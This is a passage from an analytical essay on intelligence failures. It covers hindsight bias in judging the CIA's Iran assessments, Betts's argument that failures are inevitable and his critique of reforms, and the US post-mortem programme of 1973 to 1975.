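Knowing the outcome also changes what a fact seems to mean. During 1978 the Shah never used his army's full strength against the protesters. CIA analysts took this restraint as a sign that the unrest was manageable, because they expected him to crack down if his throne was in danger. After he fell, the same restraint looked like weakness.

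The Shah secretly had cancer, and Jervis (2010) suggests in *Why Intelligence Fails* that he held back partly for the sake of his son, who would soon have inherited a throne that depended on the army. The CIA did not know about the illness, and one of its weekly summaries in November 1977 described the Shah as "in good health". Reports from Iran did contain scattered remarks that he seemed unwell, and a reviewer who knows about the cancer will find them hard to overlook.

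### A flood precaution, judged before and after

Once reviewers have sorted the facts, they have to decide whether the attack looked likely enough to justify a warning. American courts face a similar question in negligence cases. Under a widely used rule, a defendant should have taken a precaution if it would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. The same reasoning gives a warning threshold of *q*/*v*.

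Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people apply the rule in the same way before and after an accident. They played half an hour of recorded testimony, with slides, to 76 Stanford undergraduates. In the testimony, a city had built a drawbridge that did not need an operator in winter, when the river was usually frozen. But ice or debris might jam under the bridge and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so under the rule the city should hire one if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent.

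One group heard the testimony as a planning hearing, before any flood, and 6 of 25 (24 per cent) chose to hire the operator. Another group heard it as a trial. The city had decided against an operator, a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery. These participants were told to judge the probability from the information available when the city made its decision. Even so, 15 of 26 (58 per cent) held the city liable.

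The remaining 25 participants also heard the trial, but the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of how events might have turned out differently. These instructions made almost no difference, and 14 of the 25 (56 per cent) held the city liable. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in earlier studies where considering alternatives did reduce hindsight bias, people had to state reasons or list supporting facts, whereas these participants only had to think. To reduce the bias, an inquiry should probably require its members to write the alternatives down.

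The experiment leaves some doubt about how the outcome affected people. Those who held the city liable estimated the yearly chance of a flood at 17.8 per cent on average, only slightly above the 15.9 per cent estimated by those who had voted to hire the operator. Some may have overestimated the chance of a flood and so found the city at fault, which would be hindsight bias. Others may have blamed the city first and then picked a number above 10 per cent to match, which is closer to outcome bias.

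Kamin and Rachlinski also admit that the people at the planning hearing may have been the ones who were wrong, if they underestimated a danger that had not yet occurred. The testimony suggests they were not wrong, because a meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, or about 8 per cent, and a flood also required something to block the bridge.

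The participants were students who judged alone. Unlike a planning hearing, a trial also invites blame, which makes the two harder to compare. But an intelligence inquiry invites blame too, because it starts after the damage and the public expects it to find someone responsible.

Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, proposed a way to divide the blame for an intelligence failure. His essay appears in Bruce (2016), *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. Davis would blame the analysts if they failed to use one of their regular methods that would have produced a sound judgment. He would blame managers if other priorities had kept a suitable method out of regular use, and leaders if politics had. If no available method would have worked, he would "blame history".

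A scheme that allows for nobody being at fault is useful, but applying it requires knowing whether a method *would have* produced a sound judgment. A reviewer who already knows the answer can easily imagine reaching it by almost any method.

### Hindsight in written accounts

Writing a report together, arguing over drafts and citing sources might remove the biases of a committee's individual members. Wikipedia offers a partial test, since many people write each article and its rules require reliable sources. Aileen Oeberst, Marcel Meuer, Steffen Nestler and other psychologists compared versions of articles from before and after an event to see whether the later text made the event look more predictable.

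Researchers found hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles about disasters but not in articles about other kinds of event, such as elections. *Reception and production of scientific information in Wikipedia*, a summary of the research project, reports that biased articles increased hindsight bias in their readers. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2023) followed this up with another field study and three experiments, described in *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?*

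Collective writing does not always carry hindsight bias, but a surprise attack is more like a disaster than an election. Part of the result may also not be bias, since an article about a nuclear plant *should* say more about its weaknesses after an accident has exposed them. New knowledge is hard to separate from bias, both in such articles and in a post-mortem. Most people will learn about the attack from the published report and never see the files, so they cannot correct any bias in it.

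### Jervis's criticism of post-mortems

Jervis kept writing about post-mortems for four decades after his work on Iran. In *Why Postmortems Fail* (2022), he criticised them for using hindsight naively, for assuming that a wrong conclusion must come from bad reasoning, and for neglecting comparison. The Iran study illustrates all three points well, partly because he and Devlin tried to avoid these faults and did not entirely succeed.

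Devlin and Jervis distinguished several meanings of "intelligence failure". The CIA failed in the plain sense that it did not foresee what happened. It also had evidence of the Shah's vulnerability and did not recognise it. Devlin and Jervis thought it much harder to say whether the CIA's judgment was unreasonable given the information it had, and they gave no short answer. According to Jervis, people often avoid this question by reasoning backwards, concluding that because the answer was wrong, the procedures and ways of thinking must have been flawed.

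CIA analysts had good reasons to expect the Shah to stay in power. Devlin and Jervis could think of no other recent case in which a mass uprising had overthrown a regime with large, working and united security forces. The army stayed loyal until very late in 1978, as the analysts had said it would, and the Shah had crushed protests by force in 1963. The people who expected him to fall had not necessarily reasoned any better. Most had long thought him weak, and Devlin and Jervis suspected that these people's earlier predictions included several false alarms.

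The study did find serious errors. The analysts' optimism depended on two beliefs, that the Shah would use force if the situation became serious and that the opposition would split. Hardly anything short of a revolution could prove either belief wrong, because a crackdown or a split could always come later. The analysts did not notice this, so they could not warn their readers about it. The CIA also produced no paper mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown. Jervis concluded that better analysis would have made the CIA less certain but would not have fundamentally changed its view.

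Jervis compared the analysts with journalists and foreign diplomats, who were under no pressure from American policy to support the Shah. As far as he could tell, these observers had not seen the danger much sooner, so he rejected the popular explanation that American support for the Shah had blinded the analysts to the Shah's weakness. He also rejected the common story that the CIA had depended on SAVAK, the Shah's secret police, for its information, because he checked the reports on Iran's internal politics and found that almost none came from SAVAK.

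Testing other explanations requires evidence from outside Iran. For example, American officials had few contacts with the Shah's opponents, which may have contributed to the failure. To find out whether it did, Devlin and Jervis would have had to compare Iran with similar countries where the CIA had such contacts. They said so, but their assignment covered only one case, which the CIA had picked because it went badly.

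Their study faulted managers for not directing analysts to the important questions. William Leonhart, a former ambassador who reviewed the study for the CIA, objected that it never documented what the managers had or had not done, and Jervis later agreed. He had worked mainly from written files, which contained few comments by managers, and he had thought it significant that no analyst mentioned any help from them. That is weak evidence of neglect, and it would have seemed even weaker if the Shah had stayed in power.

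### Zegart's reply

An agency can use hindsight bias as an excuse. When the political scientist Amy Zegart wrote a book about why the CIA and FBI failed to adapt before the attacks of 11 September 2001, some readers asked whether she was just relying on hindsight. Zegart (2007), in *9/11*, replied that the defects had been documented years earlier. She had found a dozen unclassified studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001, which made 340 recommendations in total. The government did nothing about 268 of these (79 per cent) and fully carried out only 35, most of which called for further study.

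About 84 per cent of the recommendations concerned four problems: agencies did not share information, did not work as a team, set priorities badly and had too few good human sources. The official investigations after the attacks identified the same weaknesses. Zegart adds that the director of the CIA publicly named terrorism among the top threats to the United States every year from 1994, and that in 1999 the secretary of defense predicted a terrorist attack on American soil.

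This is a good answer to the claim that critics noticed the defects only because of the attacks, but it does not establish that the reforms would have prevented the attacks. The four problems are so general that they would fit most intelligence failures, and Zegart judged how well they matched after she knew what had happened. The match would be more convincing if specific recommendations had described the breakdowns that investigators later found. The public warnings likewise show that leaders knew of the threat, but not that anyone could have foreseen these particular attacks.

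Jervis accepted that an inquiry cannot do without hindsight. The Chilcot inquiry into Britain's part in the 2003 Iraq war stated several times that its criticisms did not depend on hindsight, but Jervis (2017) observes in *The mother of all post-mortems* that the inquiry existed only because people widely agreed that the war had been unnecessary and a failure. Outcomes can also be legitimate evidence. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for not considering systematically whether an outcome is evidence of how probable it was or how well someone decided.

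### Separating fair criticism from hindsight

One test of a criticism is whether it would still hold if events had gone the other way. Jervis says that if Iraq had turned out to have active weapons programmes, few people would have cared that the intelligence agencies had been too certain that it did. The agencies would still have been too certain. Similarly, the lack of planning for the occupation would have been a failure even if the Iraqis had managed a peaceful transition by themselves.

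Heuer suggests that overseers ask a similar question: if the opposite outcome had occurred, would it have been predictable from the information available? If the Shah had stayed in power, a reviewer could easily have explained it by pointing to the loyal army, the crackdown of 1963 and the divisions among his opponents. Since the information could have supported either outcome, it is unfair to blame the analysts simply for expecting the wrong one. They can still fairly be blamed for relying on beliefs they had no way to check, which would have been a mistake whether or not the Shah fell.

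Dated documents are the best evidence of what people knew and thought at the time. Before the Iraq war, British intelligence received a description of glass spheres filled with poison gas. It considered the description credible but also noted that the spheres were remarkably similar to a weapon in the film *The Rock*. A reviewer who argues that the agency trusted this source too much can cite the agency's own doubt rather than claim that anyone sensible would have been suspicious.

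Recollections are much weaker evidence than notes made at the time. Davis writes that one top official, reading reports shortly before the 1973 war, "smelled gun smoke in the air" but passed on the analysts' reassuring assessment anyway. That may be true, but the official said it afterwards. When Jervis interviewed the CIA's Iran analysts, they remembered well what they had thought but were often badly wrong about when they had thought it, even though some of the events were only three or four months old.

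Dissent recorded at the time can show that another interpretation was available. In August 1978 the CIA's senior political analyst on Iran said that the country was not in a revolutionary or even a "pre-revolutionary" situation. Yet *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran* cites as a contrarian view a CIA paper dated 8 August 1978, which suggested that change was close. The State Department official responsible for Iran was also more pessimistic than the CIA, though little of his thinking reached its analysts. Reviewers can therefore reasonably ask why the CIA did not give its readers more than one interpretation.

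Almost every forecast has dissenters, so an inquiry that looks hard enough will usually find someone who was right. It should also check what evidence that person gave and how often they had predicted trouble that never came.

Another approach is to give the evidence to people who do not know what happened. Gordon (2014), in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, describes an exercise in which Israeli intelligence cadets read disguised versions of reports like those available before the 1973 war and estimate the chance of an attack. The cadets fail to predict it year after year. Gordon heard this from colleagues who had served in Israeli intelligence and gives no figures, so it is only an anecdote. The cadets also have less experience than the analysts of 1973 did. How the instructors chose the reports matters too, because if they mostly picked ones that now look significant, the cadets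 failed at an easier task than the original analysts faced.

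## Betts's argument that intelligence failures are inevitable

If trained readers who don't know the ending still fail to predict the 1973 war, the difficulty of the task may be more to blame than the original analysts. Richard Betts, who had worked on the staffs of the Senate's intelligence committee and, briefly, the National Security Council, took that view in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978). He thought many sources of error were "unresolvable paradoxes and dilemmas rather than curable pathologies", so better organisation could not prevent another Pearl Harbor, although many reformers of the time hoped it would.

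For Betts, a pathology is a fault that someone can correct without doing damage elsewhere, such as a cable that goes to the wrong office. A dilemma is a choice between two dangers. If an agency shares its secrets widely, some will leak, but if it guards them closely, the analyst who needs them may never see them. Betts accepted that agencies have pathologies and should correct them, but he thought the major failures came mostly from dilemmas.

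### Why reform cannot remove the causes

Betts's first premise is that the evidence is ambiguous. Major failures usually happen when reliable facts are scarce, or when there are so many conflicting facts that several interpretations fit. They are rare when the facts are plain and undisputed, because an agency then only has to pass them on.

Betts's second premise is that ambiguous evidence leads to ambivalent judgment. An honest analyst with conflicting evidence has to report uncertainty, and a leader can read a hedged report as support for whatever he already planned to do. An analyst who leaves out the hedges gives clearer advice but will sometimes be plainly wrong. Betts also cites research suggesting that uncertainty makes leaders less willing to admit that their own aims conflict.

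The third premise is that reforms decay. Because disasters are rare, procedures that exist only to prevent them tend to give way to more urgent daily work. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance aircraft, and the armed forces responded with stricter checks on the risks of such flights. Generals and admirals oversaw the checks at first, but within a year a major was spot-checking the paperwork and the staff had gone back to quick, rough assessments. Betts quotes the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who wrote that in most organisations "time subverts intelligence", because established doctrine and peace between departments eventually matter more than knowledge.

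These three premises concern analysts and their agencies. Betts's fourth is that leaders usually make the decisive mistakes. He thought that analysts make them only occasionally, and that those who collect information seldom do. He applied this to warnings of attack, to judgments of how a country's own operations are going, and to the long-range estimates behind defence planning. In the Vietnam War, for example, the bombing continued even though the CIA repeatedly doubted that it was achieving much. Some of the agency's reports were more hopeful.

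Leaders discount warnings partly because they have policies to defend and partly because they have no time to read them. Betts remarks that even as a junior National Security Council staff member, he could not read all the analyses relevant to his work. A president has far more to read and less time to do it. Betts concluded that intelligence failure cannot be separated from policy failure, because leaders interpret intelligence while making policy and often dismiss estimates that prove correct. A later essay in War on the Rocks, a defence website, likewise suggests that better analytic methods leave the main problem unfixed, comparing them to new tyres on a car with engine trouble.

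The fourth premise is the weakest. It is a claim about frequency, but Betts supports it with well-known cases instead of a count. One of his own footnotes on the 1973 war is also evidence against it. There he blames the failure largely on a readiness to disregard signs of attack because they contradicted finished reports in which analysts had played down the danger.

### Worst-case analysis

Even a reform that survives may only replace one weakness with another. After North Korea captured the intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968, the Defense Intelligence Agency was in trouble for mislaying a message that might have prevented the loss. The colonel responsible began microfilming incoming cables to keep a record of who had received them. The filming delayed the cables by three or four hours, so an analyst could now miss something urgent. Betts found the same pattern in six larger remedies, beginning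 with worst-case analysis.

Worst-case analysis means treating any sign of a threat as real, even if the evidence against it is stronger. This approach always looks wise after a disaster, because it would have caught that particular attack. After the surprise attack of 1973, many Israelis concluded that the country should mobilise in future even on doubtful evidence.

In the worked example from the first section, analysts who warned only when sign X appeared had 160 hits, 40 misses and 1,960 false alarms. Worst-case analysis would have them warn in all 10,000 situations. This would turn the 40 misses into hits but add 7,840 false alarms, or 196 for each extra hit. By the *q*/*v* rule, those extra warnings are worth issuing only if being surprised is at least 197 times as harmful as an alert.

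A figure of 197 times may not be absurd for a small country that might not survive a surprise attack, so the arithmetic alone isn't enough to reject worst-case analysis. Betts also objected that repeated mobilisation would strain Israel's economy and that alerts can provoke the other side. When Egyptian President Anwar Sadat offered to visit Jerusalem in November 1977, the Israeli chief of staff suspected that the offer was cover for an attack. Israeli manoeuvres in Sinai led to Egyptian ones, which raised the risk of an accidental war just before a visit that opened the way to peace.

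His most damaging objection is that leaders take warnings less seriously once they become routine, as Israel's chief of staff had found after an alert in May 1973. In the worked example, about one warning in 13 comes true before the reform and only one in 50 afterwards, and leaders will probably notice the change. If they ignore warnings at random and act on fewer than 80 per cent of them, they will be ready for fewer than 160 of the 200 attacks. The country would then be worse prepared than when its analysts warned only on X, and it would still be paying for thousands of needless alerts.

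Betts accepted that leaders can sensibly prepare for an attack they think unlikely, as people insure their houses against fire. But he objected to analysts building this precaution into their estimates by calling an attack probable because it would be terrible.

### The other five remedies

The political scientist Alexander George proposed giving leaders a managed debate, called *multiple advocacy*, in which every serious view has a capable defender. George stipulated that no side should have a large advantage in power, information, competence or bargaining skill. Betts answered that an organisation can equalise very little beyond resources and the right to speak. Even if it could equalise the rest, bad arguments would gain as much support as good ones. The leader, who usually isn't an expert, would still have to decide between experts who disagree.

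Debate also cannot help when leaders have already heard the other side. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a long memorandum arguing against a wider war in Vietnam. CIA director John McCone raised his own doubts about the strategy in April 1965, but President Johnson still escalated the war.

Sometimes nobody in the system holds the view that turns out to be correct. *Devil's advocacy* assigns one person to argue for such a view anyway. Betts thought that an official devil's advocate would probably do little harm, but that leaders would soon dismiss someone who objects because the job requires it. The ritual might also falsely reassure them that they had considered everything.

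American agencies tried devil's advocacy nonetheless. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, a history in the CIA's journal, describes a little-known effort to create a programme after the 1973 war and discusses it in connection with the Hamas attack of October 2023. Israel also adopted a form of devil's advocacy, and Hamas still surprised it, so the remedy is not sufficient. Finding out whether it helps at all would require knowing how often a devil's advocate had changed a judgment and whether the change was for the better.

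*Consolidation* merges offices or gives one of them the final word, so that leaders receive fewer reports and scattered evidence is more likely to reach the same office. It also removes independent checks, leaving nobody to challenge the central office when it is wrong. American reformers complained of too many separate agencies. In Israel, military intelligence dominated the national estimate before the 1973 war, and Israelis afterwards wanted more competition.

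Betts matched each of six reforms that Israelis proposed after the 1973 war, including a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit, with an American body or procedure. The United States had these arrangements in 1973 and also failed to foresee the attack. This comparison is among his best evidence, because the two systems were organised differently and faced the same event. But it covers only one war, and American analysts may have relied on the Israelis, who were closer and had more at stake.

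*Sanctions and incentives* would punish dishonest or careless analysts and reward good ones. But when evidence is ambiguous, it is hard to tell a dishonest estimate from an honest one that proved wrong. Threats encourage analysts to hedge, or to lean towards whichever error their superiors punish less. An agency that punishes only failures to warn, for example, in effect lowers its threshold for issuing warnings, even if it never decided to do so.

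Protecting analysts from pressure also has a drawback, because leaders may ignore analysts who stay entirely aloof from their concerns. Military promotion rules had discouraged able officers from going into intelligence, an incentive problem that Betts considered a plain pathology. By the early 1970s the army, navy and air force had corrected it in their own intelligence agencies.

The last remedy, *cognitive rehabilitation*, would teach leaders to notice their own preconceptions. Betts doubted that busy people who had succeeded by being decisive would change how they think because a theorist advised it. Everyone also needs preconceptions to make sense of a mass of reports. Fischhoff's finding that warning people about hindsight bias doesn't reduce it somewhat supports this pessimism. People who are repeatedly told in training that they are overconfident may also become underconfident instead.

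Correcting one kind of failure can also make an agency more prone to the opposite kind. A Senate committee partly blamed the intelligence failure in the 1974 Cyprus crisis on leaders who paid attention to the latest raw reports and neglected considered analysis. In 1973 the mistake had been to trust considered analysis over the raw signs. A rule to give more weight to either would have helped in one crisis and hurt in the other.

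Betts shows convincingly that each remedy has drawbacks, but not that the drawbacks cancel the benefits. In the article's abstract he calls the remedies either impractical or "mixed blessings", and a mixed blessing can still be well worth having. Whether never losing a cable justifies a three-hour delay in the message centre depends on how often cables are lost and how often three hours matter. The article contains no such figures, so it makes a much stronger case for caution about reform than against making any changes.

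### Successes and "tolerance for disaster"

Betts also thought that people judge intelligence by its worst failures. According to a 2012 E-International Relations essay on his article, he used the phrase "failure in perspective" for the idea that a failure looks much worse by itself than beside the ratio of successes to failures. Betts borrowed a baseball comparison from the political scientist Klaus Knorr, who hoped to raise intelligence's batting average from perhaps .275 to .301. A batter with either average fails more often than he succeeds, but the difference is valuable over a season.

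In an Army War College podcast with Betts, War Room describes intelligence successes, such as thwarted attacks, as far more numerous than failures but less noticed. This is plausible, but no public count supports it. Agencies keep many successes secret, sometimes for good reasons, and they also benefit when outsiders assume that successes are common.

The ratio can also make a poor record look good. Betts repeats a story about an official who worked in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war, and he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. Those two errors were the world wars, yet his ratio was very good, like that of the office in the worked example that never warned.

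Betts ends by recommending "tolerance for disaster", which he admits is outrageously fatalistic. He means that governments should expect some warnings to fail, and should not rebuild their agencies after each failure as though the right design could prevent another. On this view, they should also prepare for surprise as well as try to predict it. In his book *Surprise Attack* (1982), Betts urged Western governments to plan defences that could survive a late or ineffective response to warning.

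### What "inevitable" claims

Betts's argument supports the claim that, over a long enough period, some intelligence failures will occur whatever reforms a government adopts. The title may suggest the stronger claim that nobody could have prevented the failures he discusses. A simple calculation shows how some failures can be inevitable over time even though reform works and each failure is avoidable.

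If an agency misses a proportion *m* of attacks, and each attack is independent of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of *n* attacks is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. In the worked example, *m* was 20 per cent, and a better sign reduced it to 10 per cent. Like that example, the figures below are artificial.

| Share of attacks missed | Expected misses in 50 attacks | Chance of at least one miss in 10 attacks | Chance of at least one miss in 50 attacks |
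|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 5 | 65% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 10% | 39% |

Cutting the miss rate from 20 to 5 per cent would prevent three-quarters of the misses, but the agency would still be very likely to miss at least one of 50 attacks. When it did, the public might well conclude that the costly reform had achieved nothing.

The calculation assumes that *m* cannot reach zero, which Betts has to establish. Strictly speaking, it can reach zero if analysts warn every time. Betts replies with his case against worst-case analysis, which is that leaders stop listening to constant warnings, so the failure moves from the analysts to the leaders. His claim is therefore that no way of organizing the whole process, from evidence to response, will catch every attack while imposing only burdens that a government would keep accepting.

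### The later restatements

Betts continued to argue that intelligence failures are inevitable after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the discovery that Iraq did not have the weapons American intelligence had described. He reused his old subtitle, "Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable", for the second chapter of *Enemies of Intelligence* (Betts, 2007). He warns that even the best intelligence systems "will have big failures" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print*, 2007). He still advised small changes over radical ones.

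Betts's book sorts the causes of failure into three groups, according to *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review by Dujmovic (2007) in the CIA's journal. *Outside enemies* are foreign adversaries who hide their plans. *Innocent enemies* are organisational faults such as negligence, gaps in coverage and missing skills. *Inherent enemies* are the limits of human thought and the trade-offs of the work, for instance between accuracy and speed. Betts thinks reformers spend most of their effort on the innocent enemies. He says the inherent ones are extraordinarily resistant but "not immune to defeat", a milder position than that of the 1978 abstract, which referred to unresolvable paradoxes.

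Betts considered the drawbacks of new proposals, as he had with earlier ones. In 2005 a presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction recommended more centres where analysts from different agencies would work together. Betts pointed out that such centres reduce competition between analysts, and that each may become another large bureaucracy that doesn't share its information. He also proposed that every major estimate include the views of a generalist known for unusual thinking, who would argue that things might be about to change abruptly. Dujmovic notes that the idea was hardly new, since Israel had been using something like it decades earlier. It is also close to devil's advocacy, so Betts's doubts about the devil's advocate apply to it, though less strongly if the generalist believes the argument.

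Betts examined the 11 September attacks and the Iraq estimate together in *Two Faces of Intelligence Failure* (2007), a version of one of the book's chapters. According to a review in The American Interest (2007), he judged the Iraq estimate wrong but proper given the evidence then available. He thought the main failure before 11 September was that the agencies had not collected enough unambiguous information.

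Neither verdict fits his fourth premise well. Betts still wrote in 2007 that failures happen more often "at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence". Yet he traced one of the two failures that prompted the book mainly to collection, and in the other, analysts gave leaders a mistaken estimate. Leaders made serious errors in both cases, but not simply the error one would expect from his account of leaders, which is to hear the truth and dismiss it.

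After a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, and a suicide bomber attacked a CIA base in Afghanistan a few days later, Betts called such failures "timeless problems". In the interview *Terrorism Risks and 'Timeless Problems'*, he and Gwertzman discuss trade-offs that Betts believes will never be resolved, because reducing one risk sometimes raises another or costs too much.

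Other writers reached Betts's conclusion for different reasons. Richard Posner, a federal judge, argued in the Los Angeles Times (2005) that the intelligence system can be improved but cannot be repaired the way a broken watch can. *Intelligent Design*, a 2008 article in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that failures are inevitable because it is difficult to find out what adversaries work hard to hide. On that view, failures would continue even if every leader listened carefully. The article also suggests that reform remains popular because Americans like to trace a bad event to a specific fault, which lets them believe that fixing the fault will stop the event from happening again.

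### Objections

Even if failures are inevitable, an agency is not entitled to excuse every one on that ground. A large country can be certain that some people will die on its roads next year, but a drunk driver who kills one of them is still to blame. Betts does, however, give a reason not to infer negligence from the failure alone. He writes that analysts can be "wrong for the right reasons", which is the opposite of outcome bias. Dujmovic insists that the book does not let professionals "off the hook", since Betts expects them to press unwelcome news on leaders, if necessary by "grabbing the lapels".

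A more serious worry is that no agency's record could prove Betts wrong. A missed attack fits his claim, and so do twenty years without a miss, because a failure could still come later. If the claim means only that some failure will occur eventually, it is nearly irrefutable but not very informative, since the same is true of surgery and bridge-building.

His more specific claims can be tested. He says that changes to analysis bring marginal improvement at most. If an agency halved its misses without issuing more false alarms, and sustained this for decades, that would be strong evidence against him. Researchers could test his claim that reforms decay by checking which ones people still follow five or ten years later. They could also test his claim about leaders if they agreed on a list of failures and on how to divide the responsibility. But without a record of warnings that includes the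 false alarms, nobody can tell a marginal improvement from a large one. Betts may well be right to be pessimistic about reform, but his evidence has the same gap as that of the reformers he criticises.

Amy Zegart puts much more weight on organisation. She argues that the CIA and FBI failed before 11 September because agencies struggle to reform themselves and the American political system makes it hard for anyone else to reform them. The CIA knew in early 2000 that a suspected member of al-Qaeda had an American visa, but did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001, and he became one of the hijackers. Leaders could not have dismissed a warning about him, because none reached them. The delay mattered, and it looks like the kind of organisational fault that can be fixed.

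Zegart found that the government had carried out few of the reforms proposed in the 1990s. Reforms that nobody adopted cannot have decayed or created new weaknesses, so her finding is not evidence that reform fails. But if agencies and Congress persistently refuse to make obvious changes, that obstacle may be as permanent as the ones Betts describes. Betts and Zegart therefore disagree less than their emphases suggest. They differ mainly over how much a government would gain from reorganising, which the years before 2001 cannot settle because so few of the reforms were tried.

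Uri Bar-Joseph and Jack Levy raise a different objection in *Conscious Action and Intelligence Failure* (2009). They argue that some officials knowingly distort or withhold information, to please a superior or because they are sure they know best, whereas most theories of intelligence failure, including Betts's, attribute it to honest error. In 1941 Stalin's intelligence chiefs had good reason to fear telling him that Germany would attack. In 1973, they contend, the head of Israeli military intelligence let his superiors believe that special listening devices in Egypt were operating when he had not switched them on. If so, the lack of alarming intercepts falsely reassured Israel's leaders.

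This changes the diagnosis of 1973 considerably. Ambiguous evidence explains less of the failure if one officer kept his superiors from learning how little evidence they had. Individual accountability also becomes a more promising remedy than Betts allowed, because an inquiry can establish that an officer misled his superiors about whether a device was on without judging anyone's estimate. But this does little to weaken the claim that failures are inevitable, since some officials will always deceive their superiors, and deception causes failures in addition to those caused by honest error.

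Ephraim Kam, a former Israeli intelligence officer, took up Betts's question in *Surprise Attack: The Victim's Perspective* (1988). He compared surprise attacks that took place from the Second World War to 1973, and traced the errors from the individual analyst through the small group and the organisation to the leader. He too concluded that surprise is very hard to avoid and that reform can achieve only modest gains. But he attributes failure to analysts much more than Betts does, because they form a picture of the enemy's intentions and then fit each new report into it. On Kam's account, better listening by leaders would help less, because the assessment that reaches them is often already wrong. This explains 1973 better than Betts's argument does, though Betts's fits Vietnam better. Kam studied only surprises, so his cases cannot show how often analysts with equally fixed ideas turned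 out to be right.

Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, returns to Betts's paradox that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. Wirtz observes that this paradox drives much of the research on intelligence, since it seems that someone ought to find a way to use those signals. Part of the paradox disappears when quiet situations are also considered, because the same signals, like X in the worked example, also appear in many files that nobody has a reason to open.

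## Which warnings are investigated

The cases so far might suggest that governments investigate only the attacks they failed to foresee. A fair test needs a full list of one organisation's reviews, including any that don't fit the claim. Richard Shryock provides one in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975*. He ran the programme, in which the American intelligence agencies examined their own performance. In 1977, after it had ended, he described its seven post-mortems and several others he thought it should have written.

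Shryock relied on memory and press reports, so his account may contain errors, and he was hardly neutral, because he hoped the agencies would revive the programme. But James Marchio, who evaluated intelligence analysis for the US government, has since studied the declassified files. His article in *Review of National Intelligence* supports the main outline of Shryock's account and adds much about the programme's other work.

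### Shryock's seven post-mortems

In September 1973 William Colby became director of central intelligence, the official who ran the CIA and coordinated the other American intelligence agencies. A month later Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and Colby had a small staff find out why the agencies had not expected it. The staff, soon known as the Product Review Division, did not collect or analyze intelligence itself. Its members read everything relevant that the agencies had published since May, went through thousands of raw reports and interviewed scores of officials. By September 1975 they had written six more post-mortems.

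The labels in the last column are not Shryock's. They follow the definitions in the first section.

| Subject | What the reviewers found or examined | Type of case |
|---|---|---|
| Arab-Israeli war, October 1973 | Analysts had plenty of evidence of a coming attack but predicted no war | Miss |
| Coup in Chile, September 1973 | Analysts described the growing turmoil but did not really warn that a coup was near | Miss |
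| India's nuclear test, May 1974 | An old estimate had raised the possibility, but recent reports ignored it | Miss |
| Israel's campaign on the west bank of the Suez Canal, October 1973 | How well the agencies followed fighting that had already begun | Not a warning decision |
| Coup in Cyprus, July 1974 | Analysts warned of trouble for months, then offered reassurance just before the coup | Miss |
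| Egypt, February 1975 | Agency heads warned that Arab states might attack Israel within days | False alarm |
| Seizure of the *Mayaguez*, May 1975 | No agency foresaw that Cambodia would seize an American merchant ship | Miss |

Five of the seven reports deal with misses, two of them debatable, and one deals with a false alarm. About eighteen months before India's test, a national estimate said that the country could explode a nuclear device at almost any time. Reporting on the subject then nearly stopped. The reviewers asked whether the agencies felt the estimate had fulfilled their duty, and answered only "perhaps".

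Few warnings come with an expiry date, so anyone who counts them has to choose one, and the choice can change the score. The estimate on India counts as a hit if a warning stays in force for two years, but if it lapses after six months, the estimate counts as a false alarm and India's test as a miss.

Analysts had warned since late 1973 that the Greek strongman Dimitrios Ioannidis had designs on Cyprus. In early July 1974 they passed on, and in effect endorsed, an untested source's report that he would not act soon. He sponsored a coup there in mid-July, and Turkey invaded within a week. Some officials complained that the reviewers had the advantage of hindsight. Shryock replied that of course they had, since a post-mortem comes afterwards by definition. He added that the reviewers had blamed analysts for implying that no coup was coming, after correctly warning of one in June, and not for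 failing to name the date.

The post-mortem on the 1973 war also mentions earlier false alarms, but only to help explain why analysts missed the attack. Shryock says that repeated false alarms had desensitized them. In the spring of 1973, the State Department's intelligence bureau had written that the Arabs would probably attack in the autumn if certain conditions were met, and over the summer they were. By October the analysts had forgotten this forecast, and the reviewers could not fully explain why. What happened after each earlier alarm may partly explain it, but nobody had written a post-mortem on those alarms.

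### The false alarm of February 1975

The one false alarm on Shryock's list began when the United States Intelligence Board, on which the heads of the agencies sat, met to approve a new estimate on the Arab-Israeli situation. One member cited several very recent items of information and a memorandum by his own analysts, and persuaded the others to change a main judgment of the estimate to a warning that the Arabs might attack Israel within a few days.

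All the main agencies, including his, had agreed on a fairly reassuring paper only a day or so before the memorandum appeared. Officials at the Pentagon, the State Department and the National Security Council were indignant or confused. One cabled his superior that the alarm rested on faulty evidence and should be ignored. The officer responsible for the estimate thought the board had been too quick to rewrite it, and he asked Colby for a post-mortem.

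The review began because a senior official had complained that his colleagues overrode him and because important readers had received two contradictory papers within days, not because no attack came. If the agencies had all agreed on the alarm, they might not have reviewed it.

Only the head of the agency that had raised the alarm received the finished report. In 1977 Shryock still could not reveal its conclusions, but he describes two of its recommendations. One was that the board should send a disputed estimate back to its analysts instead of changing it in response to new information at the meeting. The other was that an agency contradicting a recent joint paper should say so in its own paper. Neither led to any change. By contrast, the post-mortem on the 1973 war circulated as widely as its classification allowed, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wrote to Colby that it was "outstanding".

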